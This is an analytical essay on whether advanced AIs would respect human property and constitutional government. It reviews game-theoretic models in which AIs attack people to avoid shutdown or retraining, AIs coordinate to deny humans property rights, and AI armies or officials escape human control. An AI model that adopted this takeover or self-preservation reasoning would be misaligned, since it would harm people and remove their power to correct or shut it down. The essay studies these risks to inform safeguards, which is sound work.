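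The argument depends on robots applying the same law to human property as to their own. In the nineteenth century, European governments kept strict rules about one another's colonies while taking land from Africans. Human retirees also have protections that people might lack among robots: retirees vote in large numbers, and the workers who could rob them have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves.

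### Rights that would let AIs trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026) try to show in *AI Rights for Human Safety* why AIs would choose peace. They start from present law, under which an AI is its owner's property. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its owners don't want, uses their computing power to do so, which gives them good reason to switch it off or retrain it. The AI then has a reason to stop them. Since the police and the army would take the owners' side, it may also have a reason to disable people in general.

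Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which people and AIs each either attack or leave the other side alone. The payoffs are illustrative:

| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| People leave AIs alone | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

A successful attacker takes everything that survives the fighting, and the fighting destroys the most when both sides attack. If the AIs attack, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AIs hold back, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Either way, people do better by attacking, and the same is true of the AIs. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if both had held back.

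Threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't change this, because an AI that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose. A ban on deleting AIs might help a little, even though owners would still decide what work the AIs do. In Salib and Goldstein's example, under such a ban, people get 3,500 from an obedient AI's work and the AI gets 1,500. The AI obeys because attacking would bring it only 1,000, and people prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

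But this arrangement works only if there are more than 4,000 units to share, because people must get over 3,000 and the AIs over 1,000. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both. The AIs would also have reason to doubt that people would keep to the ban, since people would lose money by doing so.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract not to fight would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as an hour of computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. Suppose a buyer values some goods at 6 and pays 3 for them. The seller receives 3 and the buyer is 3 better off. Without a court, the buyer would do better to take the goods and not pay, so the seller would refuse to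 deliver.

A gain of 3 looks trivial next to 5,000, but the two sides can trade again and again, whereas an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 rounds each side has 5,001, and the game becomes:

| | AIs attack | AIs keep trading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| People keep trading | People 0, AIs 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Attacking is now the better choice only for a side that expects the other to attack.

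Salib and Goldstein assume that a gain in the distant future is worth as much as one today. They think that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more rounds were needed. That is too optimistic, because impatience limits the value of even endless trade. If a unit in the next round is worth δ today, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, it is only 3,000.

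The formula also applies if δ is the chance that trade continues for another round. With these payoffs, even a one-in-a-thousand chance per round that AIs would stop needing people could make an attack worthwhile. Larger gains from each trade would make peace easier to sustain.

A foreseeable end to trade causes another problem. In the model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if it had to give back its earlier profits. An AI that kept those profits would compare an attack only with the trade still to come. With fewer than 1,667 rounds left, it would do better to attack, and people who saw this coming would have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace requires a series of bargains with no fixed end.

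Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, as standing aside did in Weingast's game. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to an AI. The AI should trade if it thinks the chance that people are about to attack is below one in two. If trade is worth only 5,100, that chance must be below one in eleven.

For this reason Salib and Goldstein want people to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak and people could make them work for nothing. Giving up the income from that unpaid work would show that people meant to cooperate. But Salib and Goldstein also reassure readers that rights probably wouldn't stop people from acting together against AIs after a frightening incident. AIs could draw the same conclusion, and would then have less reason to trust the rights.

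### Whether AIs would keep hiring people

This trade requires people to have something to sell. AIs might buy land or minerals from people, but only until they had bought what they wanted. After that, as Salib and Goldstein recognise, peace depends on the value of human work.

They think human work could stay valuable even if AIs were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, which would cost her $500 in lost fees. An accountant would take an hour but charge only $300, so the lawyer would save money by hiring the slower accountant. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its computers so it could use all its computing power to search for primes.

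Whether trade would give an AI a reason to respect human property depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of computer chips, people can work for it without using any, and it can pay them in goods it produces easily. If it is short of energy, which people also need to live, it gains more by taking their energy supply and doing the work itself. Comparative advantage did not keep horses in work once tractors arrived. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI with little to fear from people and little to gain from them would have no reason to keep the peace.

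Proponents also cite evidence that trade makes groups less violent. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. These results are encouraging, but in both cases the groups had similar abilities and depended on human workers.

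Peace could also leave people with much less than they own now. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side can therefore expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, and should prefer any peaceful split that gives it more. If the AIs' chance of winning rises to 95%, they can expect 76% from a war and people can expect 4%. A peaceful settlement might then leave people with anything from 4% to 24%. People would accept even a bad offer in that range, because fighting would be worse.

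To keep AIs from becoming that strong, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons. People could also build a system that would wreck advanced chip production if AIs attacked, which would hurt the AIs more than it hurt people. The duties would be hardest to enforce when they mattered most, because a fine deters an AI only while it values its place in the human economy, and threatening chip factories works only until AIs can protect them.

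### The fear of being next

Assadi doesn't assume that AIs will want to buy anything from people. He compares people's position to Alaska's. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take all of Alaska's wealth, which is about $1 trillion excluding federal property, and would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because taking one state's property would make every other owner wonder whether theirs would be taken next. People would then work and invest less, leaving less for anyone to buy.

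He also points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry and seized peasants' grain. He says in episode 48 of AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast, that industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by about 40%. Civil war and the effects of the First World War caused some of this damage, but Lenin did retreat from the policy in 1921.

Alaska's own history is less reassuring. The Tee-Hit-Ton, a group of Tlingit people in the south-east, sued after the federal government sold timber from land they claimed. In 1955 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government owed them nothing, because Congress had never formally recognised their title. Other Americans kept investing. Congress finally settled Native claims across Alaska in 1971, with 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion, after oil companies found that the claims were blocking a pipeline. Robbing Assadi's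 Alaskans would threaten everyone, because they have two senators and live in a state much like the others, but the Tee-Hit-Ton were outsiders, and few people outside Native communities were frightened by what happened to them.

Filan raised a related objection in the interview. Property rights are useful because they encourage people to work and invest, but people who did neither could lose their property without reducing production. AIs could therefore agree to rob only those who produce nothing. Every working AI would be safe under that rule, so no worker would have a reason to strike.

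Assadi answers that the AIs doing useful work today will later become obsolete too. Suppose there are three types of AI, and the weakest still does some useful jobs. As AI improves, the weakest type will lose those jobs but keep its savings. It will then be in the position people are in now, so it has a reason to oppose a rule that lets others rob the obsolete. Filan found it plausible that AI progress would continue in this way. This is a good reply because it explains why an AI would identify with people even if it didn't like them.

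The argument is less convincing for the strongest AIs, which might never expect to become obsolete. Assadi suggests that they would not rob people because they need the weaker AIs. Filan imagines that the strongest AIs do 60% of all work and the weaker ones do the other 40%. If the strongest robbed people, the weaker ones might refuse to work or demand higher wages. Filan replies that the strongest could destroy the weaker AIs too and run copies of themselves on the captured computers.

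Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could wreck their computers first, and that a small, cheap AI might always be the best choice for simple tasks. He may be right about the economics, but the threat of a strike protects people only if the weaker AIs are willing to carry it out. A promise to spare obsolete AIs might satisfy them.

An AI that expected regular upgrades might not fear obsolescence either. Assadi asked why people couldn't receive upgrades too. Filan thought AIs would be much easier to upgrade, because engineers can design them for it, whereas nobody designed the human brain to be improved.

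### Why progress has to be gradual

Assadi's argument also requires many AIs of different abilities. A single AI that could outgrow everyone else in a few days would have nobody to fear and no use for property law. Such an AI might emerge if AIs improved their own software faster and faster, which Assadi considers 5–10% likely.

Researchers who model this process ask how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if the answer is more than once, because better software makes the AI researchers more productive, and fizzles out if it is less than once. Assadi thinks recent AI research is about as likely as not to be above that threshold. But he expects lower returns in a rapid self-improvement process, because it would leave little time to build new chips or gather new data about the world.

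Without such a process, AIs should overtake people at different tasks at different times. In January 2026 Assadi noted that leading models could solve maths olympiad problems but struggled to book flights. AI has improved since, but his argument depends only on the remaining gaps closing unevenly. AIs would then spend years working alongside people, owning shares in the same companies and collecting debts through the same courts. By the time human work was worthless, overturning the law would put the AIs' own savings at risk.

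Assadi compares this with the relationship between Amazon and a man who sells ice cream on a beach. The man doesn't understand Amazon's contracts or software, but he is safe from the company because both are subject to the same law. However, AIs that held most of the power might control the police and the courts, which Amazon does not. The Cherokees lost their land even after decades under treaties with the United States.

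Property rights for AIs might also change who built them and why. If an AI could keep its wages, a developer would recover the cost of training it only if the AI wanted to hand over some of its income. Assadi thinks this would give developers a commercial reason to make AIs that wish people well. Filan objected that if developers could make an AI willing to give away its wages, they could make it do anything else they wanted, so property rights would add little. Assadi replied that later generations of AIs might drift from the first generation's goals, and people would then need the law's protection.

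He works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, so he has an interest in continued AI progress. On AXRP he guessed that the chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe would be around 5–10% even with AI property rights, and perhaps twice as high without them. He also expects AIs to own most property eventually, whatever the law. His proposal would therefore secure only a share for people, and he accepts that a war could reduce even that share.

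### A property law for AIs only

AIs could also adopt a rule that protects the property of every AI, working or obsolete, but not the property of people. Assadi's reply to Filan doesn't work against this rule, because it would still protect an AI that feared becoming obsolete. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that AIs would strongly prefer such a rule to one under which people, who would seem very slow and stupid to them, owned almost everything on Earth.

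The precedent argument assumes that AIs judge one another by how they treat people. AIs that could inspect one another's minds wouldn't need such clues. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if inspection proved too difficult, AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to inspect, or jointly build another AI that they all trusted to represent them. But people couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

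Assadi doubts that these methods would remove all distrust. One party could hide a flaw in a jointly built AI. Inspection would also have to reveal what an AI would do after its circumstances changed. An AI might sincerely intend to respect a weaker one's property today and change its mind once the weaker one was no longer useful. Even so, AIs wouldn't need to trust each other perfectly to exclude people from property protections. They would only need to believe that the exclusion wouldn't spread to AIs.

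Assadi argues that AIs could divide along many lines other than the one between AIs and people, and that few divisions of the world lead to wars of extermination. He also thinks that denying AIs rights would make that line more obvious, because every AI would have the same grievance. This is a good reason to consider giving them rights. But the line would still be easy to see if AIs had rights, as skin colour was in Virginia, and an AI could be sure that it would never become human.

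How tempting the line is depends on how much people own. Suppose that an AI has 100 units of wealth and would gain *L* more from robbing people, but that the robbery creates a chance *p* that it will later lose everything. It should hold back if *p* is greater than *L*/(100 + *L*):

| Gain from robbing people | Risk needed to deter the AI |
| --- | --- |
| 900 | More than 90% |
| 10 | More than about 9% |
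| 1 | More than about 1% |

Fear of setting a precedent has to be enormous to stop AI systems from taking human property if people own nearly everything, but a slight fear is enough if people own very little. The precedent argument is therefore a much better reason to expect AI systems to respect a small human share than to expect them to respect what people own now.

Yudkowsky and Soares also ask readers to imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions by running across a board with the options written on it. They argue that a legal order so far out of line with actual abilities wouldn't last, and predict that people would soon hold the real power, although nobody could say exactly when or how.

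The prediction about the city is surely right, but the mice in it have most of the wealth and all of the control. A small legal claim can be more durable than theirs. When the hotel owner Leona Helmsley died in 2007, she left $12 million in trust for her dog, Trouble. A judge cut the trust to $2 million, but the dog kept that much because people like dogs and respect wills. The example gives little comfort if AIs feel no such sympathy for humans.

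### What ownership would leave people

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025) that owning capital today need not secure a share of tomorrow's, even if AIs respect every existing property title. Somebody has to keep deciding what to invest in, and people might choose badly or depend on AI managers who served their own interests. People also spend part of their income on living expenses, while an AI might reinvest almost all of its profits.

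Even a steady difference in growth would eventually make human ownership unimportant. Suppose that people begin with 90 units of wealth and AIs with 10, and that human wealth grows by 5% a year and AI wealth by 20%:

| Year | People's wealth | AIs' wealth | People's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 147 | 62 | 70% |
| 20 | 239 | 383 | 38% |
| 50 | 1,032 | 91,004 | 1% |

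After 50 years, people are more than eleven times as rich as when they started, but they own about 1% of all wealth. They have lost most of their control even though nobody has stolen from them. Each of them might still live very well if the things they needed had not become much more expensive. But if AIs wanted the same land and energy, people with eleven times the money might be able to buy less of both than they could at the start.

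Britain's landed aristocracy similarly lost its dominance without being driven out. As late as the 1870s, landowners made up more than half of the country's richest men. Then cheap American grain cut the value of their farmland, while manufacturers, bankers and brewers made new fortunes. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to veto most laws. Some aristocrats still remained very rich, and the Duke of Westminster's family still owns much of Mayfair, one of the most expensive parts of London.

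Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, answers pessimists who doubt that AIs would respect human property by pointing out that societies usually leave weak individuals something. Old and disabled people often keep their homes and savings even though they could not defend them by force. He is right about individuals, but most weak people belong to groups that also contain strong people, such as their children. Societies have been much less likely to leave anything to weak groups without such connections. If AIs held most of the power, humanity would be a weak group, and its ties to the AIs would depend on how people had built those systems.

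Conquerors have sometimes spared part of such a group. Assadi told Filan that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and that the royal house of Hyderabad kept its lands throughout British rule in India. He explained that the Spanish kept the Aztec royals because this made Mexico easier to govern. The royals' property was safe partly because they were useful, and most Mexicans were not treated the same way. AIs that still had to govern people might keep a few human leaders for the same reason, but that would do little for everyone else.

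People might therefore do better to seek a small share of future wealth, which AIs would lose little by leaving alone, than to insist on owning most of it. They could try to secure that share in law while they still write the law, for instance by reserving the land they live on and enough power stations to supply it. A later government run by AIs could still tax that property until its owners had to sell, and people with no control over the government could not vote the tax down.

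## Human constitutions when government no longer depends on people

Constitutions give people votes and rights, but other people have to uphold them. Clerks count the ballots, police officers obey court orders, and soldiers accept a new commander after the old one loses an election. If AI systems did this work and also produced most of the wealth that governments tax, people might still vote, but those in power might no longer have to respect the results.

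### What governments need from people

Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI plan and now works at OpenAI, argues in *These Parchment Barriers* (2026) that political power has always depended on the cooperation of many people. Rulers needed soldiers and police to use force, officials to run the administration, and taxpayers to fund both, and any of them could refuse. Autonomous weapons, automated administration and revenue from data centres might make all three groups unnecessary, leaving most people with little bargaining power. The title comes from Madison, who doubted that written limits alone would restrain the powerful.

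Such refusals have sometimes changed history. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for eleven years, but he recalled it in 1640 because he needed money to fight the Scots. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. But a refusal only works if enough people join it. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more.

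*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a related mechanism. The paper calls a system, whether an AI, a government or an economy, aligned to the extent that it satisfies what people want. Voting helps keep a government aligned, and so does the government's need for healthy, educated and cooperative people, which gives it a reason to build schools whoever wins the election. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this need because nobody has seen a government without it.

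As an invented example, suppose a government raises 100 units of revenue a year, 80 of them by taxing people's work. Its leaders could take 10 extra units by ignoring the courts, but people would then work less and evade more tax, and revenue from their work would fall by 30%. The leaders would gain 10 units and lose 24. If people's work supplied only 20 of the 100 units, the same 30% fall would lose them only 6. The leaders would come out ahead by ignoring the courts once people's work supplied less than a third of revenue, even if the constitution stayed the same.

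States that get much of their revenue from oil are the closest existing test. Kuwait's citizens pay no income tax, and in 2024 the emir suspended the elected parliament for up to four years. Norway has remained a firm democracy, but it was one before it found oil, and it still taxes its workers. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth hinders democracy, but a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed countries over longer periods, found no such effect. A state can also depend on people's work without giving them the same rights as citizens. Qatar relies on migrants for most of its labour but keeps its generous benefits for citizens.

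The evidence from oil is therefore mixed, but it probably understates what AI could do, because the emir of Kuwait still needs human police officers and clerks.

### Elections that continue but matter less

Gradual disempowerment means people lose influence over their institutions step by step, without any AI seizing power. Governments would have ordinary reasons for each step. AI officials might be cheaper and harder to bribe, and a country that refused to use them might fall behind its rivals. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, crime falls and public services improve, while politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what the existing law is. In the worse outcome, people can't understand the laws that govern them, and the state treats its citizens as a security risk.

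Rose Hadshar, who studies the concentration of power at the research organisation Forethought, described a more specific version to Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025. She imagines parties choosing their candidates with biased AI systems run by large technology companies, so that every serious candidate approves of what those companies are doing. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete to offer voters the most generous payments, while a few very rich people decide foreign policy and investment. She doesn't expect the United States to take away the vote, but in this scenario votes affect only the size of the payments.

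Kulveit and colleagues argue that courts, businesses, the press and elected governments may not correct one another before things go this far, because influence between institutions can work against people as easily as for them. A government can regulate tobacco companies, for example, but tobacco companies have also lobbied governments and shaped public opinion. Using one institution to repair another can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everybody an income, people would come to depend on the government just as it stopped depending on them.

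That last worry is too strong. Millions of pensioners already live on government payments, and politicians treat them carefully because they vote. Dependence on the government becomes dangerous when elections no longer decide who governs. Whether elections still decide that depends on who would enforce a result that the government disliked.

Hadshar thinks the best objection is that almost everybody, including some of today's elite, would lose from extreme concentration of power and so would have reason to prevent it. She replies that events might move too fast, war or unemployment might distract people, and many owners of capital might grow rich enough not to resist. People would face the same coordination problem as in Weingast's game, but with less time to solve it.

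*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions a different part of the argument. It points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while governments still needed many human workers, those workers would keep some leverage.

Early attempts to automate government have also gone badly. *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* describes how Elon Musk's project to cut the American federal bureaucracy gave language models many open-ended tasks, which they often did very badly. AI has improved much since then, so the failures are weak evidence about the future. The article's criticism of the idea behind the project is more lasting. An official who answers to the law as well as to the leader is a check on the leader, and a perfectly obedient AI would remove that check even if it never made a mistake. Replacing officials with AI looks like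 pure gain only to someone who thinks officials exist just to carry out the leader's programme.

### Whether aligned AIs should hold office

The blogger Scott Alexander accepts that automation would remove the old restraints on tyrants, and concludes that people may be safer with aligned AIs in positions of control. He doesn't think dividing command of an AI army among several people would solve the problem, because even if the president, the Speaker of the House and the military chiefs all had to approve its orders, they could agree to rule together. Requiring most voters to approve each order would be safer, but he doubts any country would do it. He would rather have AI soldiers that value democracy and would refuse to obey anyone who tried to end it.

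Alexander thinks of government as a service. He thinks that if machines can collect rubbish more safely than people, cities should let them, and that the same goes for making laws. He rejects the separate idea that AIs should replace humans or override their interests.

He discusses five proposals, from weakest to strongest. Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, gives all their names, though he would prefer billions of AIs working for eight billion people:

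1. Kemalist AI: military AIs protect democracy while people go on governing.
2. President Claude: a constitutional amendment lets an AI, named here after Anthropic's model, run for president against human candidates.
3. Parliament of Angels: each person has an AI representative that votes and negotiates as that person would with more time and knowledge, and the person can overrule it.
4. Night Watchman: the name recalls the "night-watchman state", a philosophers' term for a government that only protects people from force and fraud.
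5. God: a supremely wise and kind AI takes charge of everything. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, objects to handing over control and quotes Alexander's suggested prompt for it: "Please arrange the universe as you see fit."

The second and third proposals depend on the first. Voters could remove an AI president, or overrule their AI representatives, only if the army accepted their decision.

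The first proposal's name refers to Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic, and the republic's history is also a warning about the proposal. For decades the Turkish army saw itself as the guardian of Atatürk's secular principles. It overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and after the first coup the new rulers hanged the deposed prime minister, Adnan Menderes. Both times the officers believed they were saving the republic, and both times they returned power to civilians. An AI army would also have to distinguish a government that was destroying the constitution from one that was lawfully changing it. If it judged wrongly, people might have no way to overrule it.

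Alexander replies that countries already trust soldiers in this way, though he concedes that trusting AIs would be harder to undo. Human soldiers retire, have families among the people they might have to shoot, and can disagree with one another. He also assumes that the AIs are aligned, but an aligned AI could follow its maker, the president, most voters or the constitution, and these may conflict in the very crisis in which the country needs the AIs to protect it.

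Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, finds the opponents of handover no more convincing. He argues that most AI companies know people don't want handover but have no better plan, and hope somebody will work one out later, perhaps with help from wiser AIs. The computer scientist Boaz Barak suggests keeping people in control by using aligned AIs to monitor the others and stay ahead of them. Mowshowitz says this would require limiting the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know how to do that. Mowshowitz thinks the only plan at least as good as handover is not to build superintelligent AI.

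In late November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, denied that he wanted AI to govern. He said that defenders of autocracy have always promised better decisions, and that no gain in efficiency would justify giving up self-government. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) doubts this denial, based on Amodei's writings and statements by other Anthropic leaders. He also cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, but one writer's estimate is weak evidence.

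Amodei distinguishes letting an AI govern from letting it complete a task such as designing a drug or driving a car. The distinction is clear for those tasks, but much less clear for drafting a regulation or deciding which tax returns to audit. A government could delegate thousands of these less clear tasks to AI without ever deciding to let AI govern.

### Six requirements for an AI official

Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, considers a more cautious arrangement. An AI far more capable than any human institution has one defined job, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human governments keep all other powers. They can suspend or replace the AI, and must periodically reauthorize its role. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, and tests the arrangement against six requirements:

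| Requirement | What it asks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can overseers see what it does, demand reasons and impose penalties? | Depends partly on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people prevent it from interfering in their lives at will? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
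| Subsidiarity | Do lower levels of government keep what they can do themselves? | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Could government carry on if the AI failed? | Fails, but better design might help |

An AI could fail the non-domination test without harming anyone. A slave with a kind master is still under the master's power, and Rost applies the same standard to a kind AI that nobody could stop. Subsidiarity fails because governments would be tempted to give more jobs to an AI that did its first one well. Each new delegation could be democratic and sensible, but together they could leave lower governments with little to do.

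Legislators may not understand a central bank's models, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor, and help choose a successor. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. Rost argues that with a vastly more capable AI, they would all fail for the same reason. Overseers couldn't judge the AI's work independently, so they wouldn't know whether its explanation was honest, whether it deserved a penalty, or when to shut it down.

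One could object that a superhuman AI was bound to fail Rost's tests, because they come from democratic theories that assume citizens can understand their rulers. Rost replies that the tests aren't rigged, since they give mixed results for existing institutions. This is only a partial answer. The AI fails on legitimacy largely because its reasoning is by definition beyond human understanding, and Rost accepts that the result would change if better tools could make that reasoning understandable. It fails on resilience largely because Rost considers a single AI. Several AIs with different aims might remove that weakness, though people would still have to know which to believe.

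### AI soldiers that refuse unlawful orders

A would-be dictator has to persuade many human officers, and a few refusals may be enough to stop him. Suppose a coup needs all of its 100 officers, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The coup would succeed about 0.6% of the time. If copies of one AI model held all 100 posts and always made the same decision, it would succeed 95% of the time. Real officers influence one another, so the true gap is smaller. If the model reliably refused, the same uniformity would be an advantage, because the dictator couldn't do what Xu's superiors did and replace a copy that refused with a more obedient one.

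Much therefore depends on who trains the model and who can change it later. Developers could write limits into their contracts, as Anthropic did when the Department of Defense began using Claude in classified work in 2024. According to Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, the contract restricted mass domestic surveillance and weapons that find and kill people without human involvement. The department expanded the contract in 2025 with those limits in place, then tried to remove them. When Anthropic refused, the department dropped the company as a contractor and designated it a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for companies such as Huawei. A developer's refusal is weak protection if the government can punish the company and buy from a competitor, and few people want a private company to decide what their army may do.

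Legislation could require every supplier's military AIs to refuse to cancel elections or arrest legislators, and let inspectors chosen by the legislature and the courts test each model before the army used it. The inspectors could also look for secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes an AI serve one person. Hadshar told Qureshi that such audits would help, but might only improve one power-seeker's odds at another's expense. Ball wants high-stakes AI actions to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, which would also let courts punish those responsible.

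People's leverage under such a law would come from controlling changes to the models. If one official could retrain the army, he could turn it against the constitution, but if nobody could, people would be stuck with any mistake in its training. One compromise would let any one of several institutions switch off an AI weapon, but require all of them, including the opposition party, to agree before changing whom it obeyed. An enemy could then disarm the country by capturing or bribing one institution.

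### A separate AI for each branch

Hadshar wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have AI as good as the executive's. This is a sensible answer to the problem Rost describes, since a committee that couldn't assess a military plan by itself could ask its own AI to look for flaws. To keep the branches independent, Madison thought each should have little say in appointing and paying another's officials. For the same reason, no branch should choose, fund or update another's AI.

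The legislature could enforce this through its control of the budget, as long as the executive had no other source of money. If the executive earned its own income from government data centres, it would have the financial independence from the legislature that Charles I wanted. The law could send that income to an account that only the legislature could release, but somebody would still have to block an illegal withdrawal. Separate systems would also be less independent than they looked if one company supplied them all, and even AIs from different companies might make the same mistakes or cooperate with one another.

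Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth power in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. They want each of the four to check the others, with authority spread across many institutions. This might help people notice when an AI system has gained too much influence. But they acknowledge that their plan relies on liberal democratic institutions, which automation might weaken.

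Separate AIs would mainly give people warning. A court's AI might recognise an illegal order immediately, but the court would still need somebody to stop the order from being carried out. The Cherokees, for example, lost their land even though they had won their case against Georgia.

### Vetoes and human posts

People could also keep a veto over AI officials' decisions, but they couldn't review every decision. Suppose AI systems made a million government decisions a day and 500 reviewers could each examine 20. The reviewers would see 1% of the decisions, and might not understand those. Vetoes make more sense for a few decisions that people can recognise as important, such as starting a war, postponing an election or changing what the AIs are trained to do.

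It also matters what happens if people do nothing. The U.S. Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so the army's money runs out unless Congress acts. An AI army's authority could expire in the same way. This is safer than letting the authority continue until somebody objects, because a ruler who frightened or divided the legislature into inaction would lose the army.

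Someone still has to enforce an expiry date. Roman dictators held office for at most six months, and Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days. But in 44 BC Julius Caesar, who had the loyalty of a victorious army, became dictator for life. An AI army would be more likely to stop on time if it physically needed something that people controlled, such as electricity or codes that expired. The people who held the codes would have to be numerous, hard to replace and answerable to different institutions. They could then refuse to cooperate, as soldiers and taxpayers once could.

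Kulveit and colleagues give good reason to doubt that governments would keep such posts for long, since each would slow a country down in competition with its rivals. An agreement between rival countries to keep them would help if each could check that the other was complying. Some countries already accept a similar drawback in their courts. Juries are slower and less expert than judges, but these countries keep them partly because the government then can't imprison people for serious crimes without persuading ordinary citizens to agree.
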